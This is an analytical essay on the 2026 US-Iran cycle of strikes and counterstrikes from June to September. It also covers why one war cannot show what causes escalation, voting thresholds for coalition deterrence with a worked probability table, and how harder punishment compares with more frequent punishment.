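### Strikes and counterstrikes, June to September 2026

A ceasefire in April paused the 2026 war, but the fighting never fully stopped. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes a common pattern in which Iran attacked commercial ships, the United States responded with limited strikes, and Iran then attacked American allies in the Gulf.

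One round began after Israel and Iran traded direct strikes on June 7. An American helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz the next day, and Trump blamed Iran. The United States struck Iranian air defences and radar sites on June 9. In *U.S. Completes Strikes in Response to Iran’s Attack on Apache* (2026), CENTCOM, the American regional command, called the strikes "a proportional response" to attacks on its forces and on commercial ships. Raufoglu reports in *Limited Strikes, Larger Signal* that American officials and security experts saw them as a limited warning.

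Iran continued the exchange by targeting American bases in Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The United States then stepped up its attacks on June 10 and 11, going beyond what War on the Rocks' *Strike, Counterstrike, Repeat* (2026) calls the "tit-for-tat approach". Iran announced a "punitive operation" against a base in Jordan and called the ceasefire "practically meaningless", according to SpaceWar's *Iran warns Mideast truce 'practically meaningless' after US strikes*. But Trump cancelled further strikes later on June 11, and on June 17 the two governments signed a memorandum that formalized the ceasefire and ended the American naval blockade.

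The next round was shorter. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Kuwait and Bahrain reported Iranian attacks, and on June 28 the United States and Iran agreed to stop, according to ABC News' *US and Iran agree to stop strikes* (2026). Despite the fighting, their negotiators met in Doha two days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*.

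The limits stopped holding in July. After repeated attacks on tankers, the United States withdrew its permission for Iranian oil sales and struck naval and defensive targets. War on the Rocks' *Fraying Deals and Rising Strikes* (2026) reports that Iran attacked in Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain. Trump declared the ceasefire "over" on July 8, and that night American forces hit 90 targets in strikes they called "offensive". Iran then attacked Jordan.

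On August 30, after a month without strikes, the United States attacked rocket launchers on the island of Larak, saying it wanted to stop Iran from laying more mines. Iran fired ballistic missiles at two air bases in Jordan in response, according to Naharnet's *Iran retaliates after first US strikes in a month* (2026). On September 1 Iran's president offered to "immediately reciprocate" if the United States returned to its commitments under the June memorandum, according to Argus Media's *Iran says it will reciprocate if US honors June deal* (2026). A tit-for-tat player also offers to cooperate once the other side does, but here each side thought the other had defected first.

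The strikes continued. Press TV's *Iran says strikes on US bases ‘legitimate self-defense’ after wedding massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, said that American strikes had killed dozens of people at a wedding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on September 5 Iran said it had fired ballistic missiles at two American military vessels, and that the United States struck three Iranian oil tankers. The next day Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's chief negotiator, announced a policy of overshooting, saying that "the era of proportionate responses has come to an end". Al-Monitor's *Iran threatens greater force if US launches more attacks* (2026) reports his promise that any further aggression will bring a faster and "more painful" response.

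### Why one war cannot identify the cause

The heavier American strikes of June 10 and 11 came just before a deal, and those of July 8 came as a ceasefire collapsed. Limited strikes preceded both the halt of June 28 and the heavier fighting in July. Counting these outcomes would not show that larger responses were worse, and the sequence does not clearly fit a spiral in which each blow provoked a bigger one.

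Even a clear pattern would have been hard to interpret, because neither side chose the size of its responses at random. A government that has already decided to fight on will strike hard and keep striking. Heavy strikes will then be correlated with long wars, whether or not the strikes prolong them.

The escalation had other causes too. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) argues that Iran was attacking because it had not achieved its war aims, above all recognized control over the strait, and hoped to wear down American resolve. The Philadelphia Inquirer instead cites the renewed American blockade, which made it nearly impossible for Iran to ship oil and left escalation as its main source of leverage.

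These explanations lead to different advice. If Iran attacked because it expected to gain, the United States needed to make attacks less profitable, perhaps by punishing them more heavily. But if Iran attacked because the blockade had left it little to lose, further economic punishment would have deterred it less and might have provoked more attacks.

The two sides also disagreed about which attacks they were answering. The American command measured its June strikes against attacks on its helicopter and on shipping, while Iran measured its own attacks against American strikes on its territory. A side can sincerely match the last attack it suffered while the other side counts the reply as a new offence. Even if they had agreed on the sequence, they had no common measure for comparing a radar station with an oil tanker. The legal rules on proportional countermeasures require such comparisons,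 but no arbitrator was available to make them.

Historians could learn more by comparing similar attacks whose results differed by chance, such as two missile attacks where an interceptor stopped one missile and missed the other. If the attacks that killed people led to larger responses and longer fighting than those that failed, the harm itself would be a likely cause. This comparison needs many attacks from different conflicts and evidence that the attackers intended similar amounts of damage.

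### The cost of doing too little

A target that holds back to avoid escalation may make the next threat profitable. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies this trade-off in a coalition whose members vote on whether to retaliate. If an attacker gains *B* when the coalition does nothing and loses *C* when it retaliates, the attacker breaks even when the chance of retaliation is *B*/(*B* + *C*).

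Suppose the coalition has four members. Each independently votes to retaliate 60% of the time after a real attack and 10% of the time after a false alarm.

| Votes needed to retaliate | Chance of retaliation after a real attack | Chance of retaliation after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 34% |
| 2 | 82% | 5% |
| 3 | 48% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.01% |

If the attacker would lose twice as much from retaliation as it could gain from attacking, the chance of retaliation must exceed one-third to deter it. Requiring three votes meets that condition and almost eliminates false alarms. Requiring unanimity makes false alarms even rarer but leaves attacks profitable. If the attacker's possible gain and loss are equal, the chance must exceed one-half, and three votes are not quite enough. A coalition that doesn't know *B* therefore has to accept more false alarms to be safe. In Aambø's simulations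 of four-member coalitions, a majority was usually the best voting threshold, but the simulated members voted independently, whereas real allies would share intelligence.

The Middle East also provides a possible example of undershooting. In the months after October 2023, groups backed by Iran attacked American and allied forces in Iraq and Syria more than 170 times, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States responded that October with strikes on two facilities, but the attacks continued. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States struck 85 targets in early February. The attacks then largely stopped for more than two months. But the most active militia had announced a pause three days before the February strikes, perhaps because it expected them or because Iran and the Iraqi government had pressed it to stop.

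In Vietnam, years of gradually increasing punishment had the opposite result. The difference may be that militias harassing American bases could stop without giving up much, whereas North Vietnam would have had to postpone or abandon unification. Increasing punishment is more likely to work when the attacker has little at stake.

The target also has to compare the two kinds of error. Suppose another offence would do it 100 units of harm and a full escalation would do it 2,000. A heavier punishment that makes another offence 30 percentage points less likely prevents 30 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of escalation by less than 1.5 points. Nobody could detect such a small change from a few past crises, so the target has to rely on judgement about which error is more likely.

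A defender can sometimes strengthen deterrence by punishing more often instead of hitting harder. A punishment of 100 that follows one offence in five has the same average deterrent effect as a punishment of 25 that follows four in five. The smaller punishment is less likely to humiliate the other side or raise its stakes, and it does less damage if the defender has blamed the wrong party. But punishing more often also gives the other side more occasions to hit back, so it is safer only if four small blows are less likely to start an escalation than one large one.
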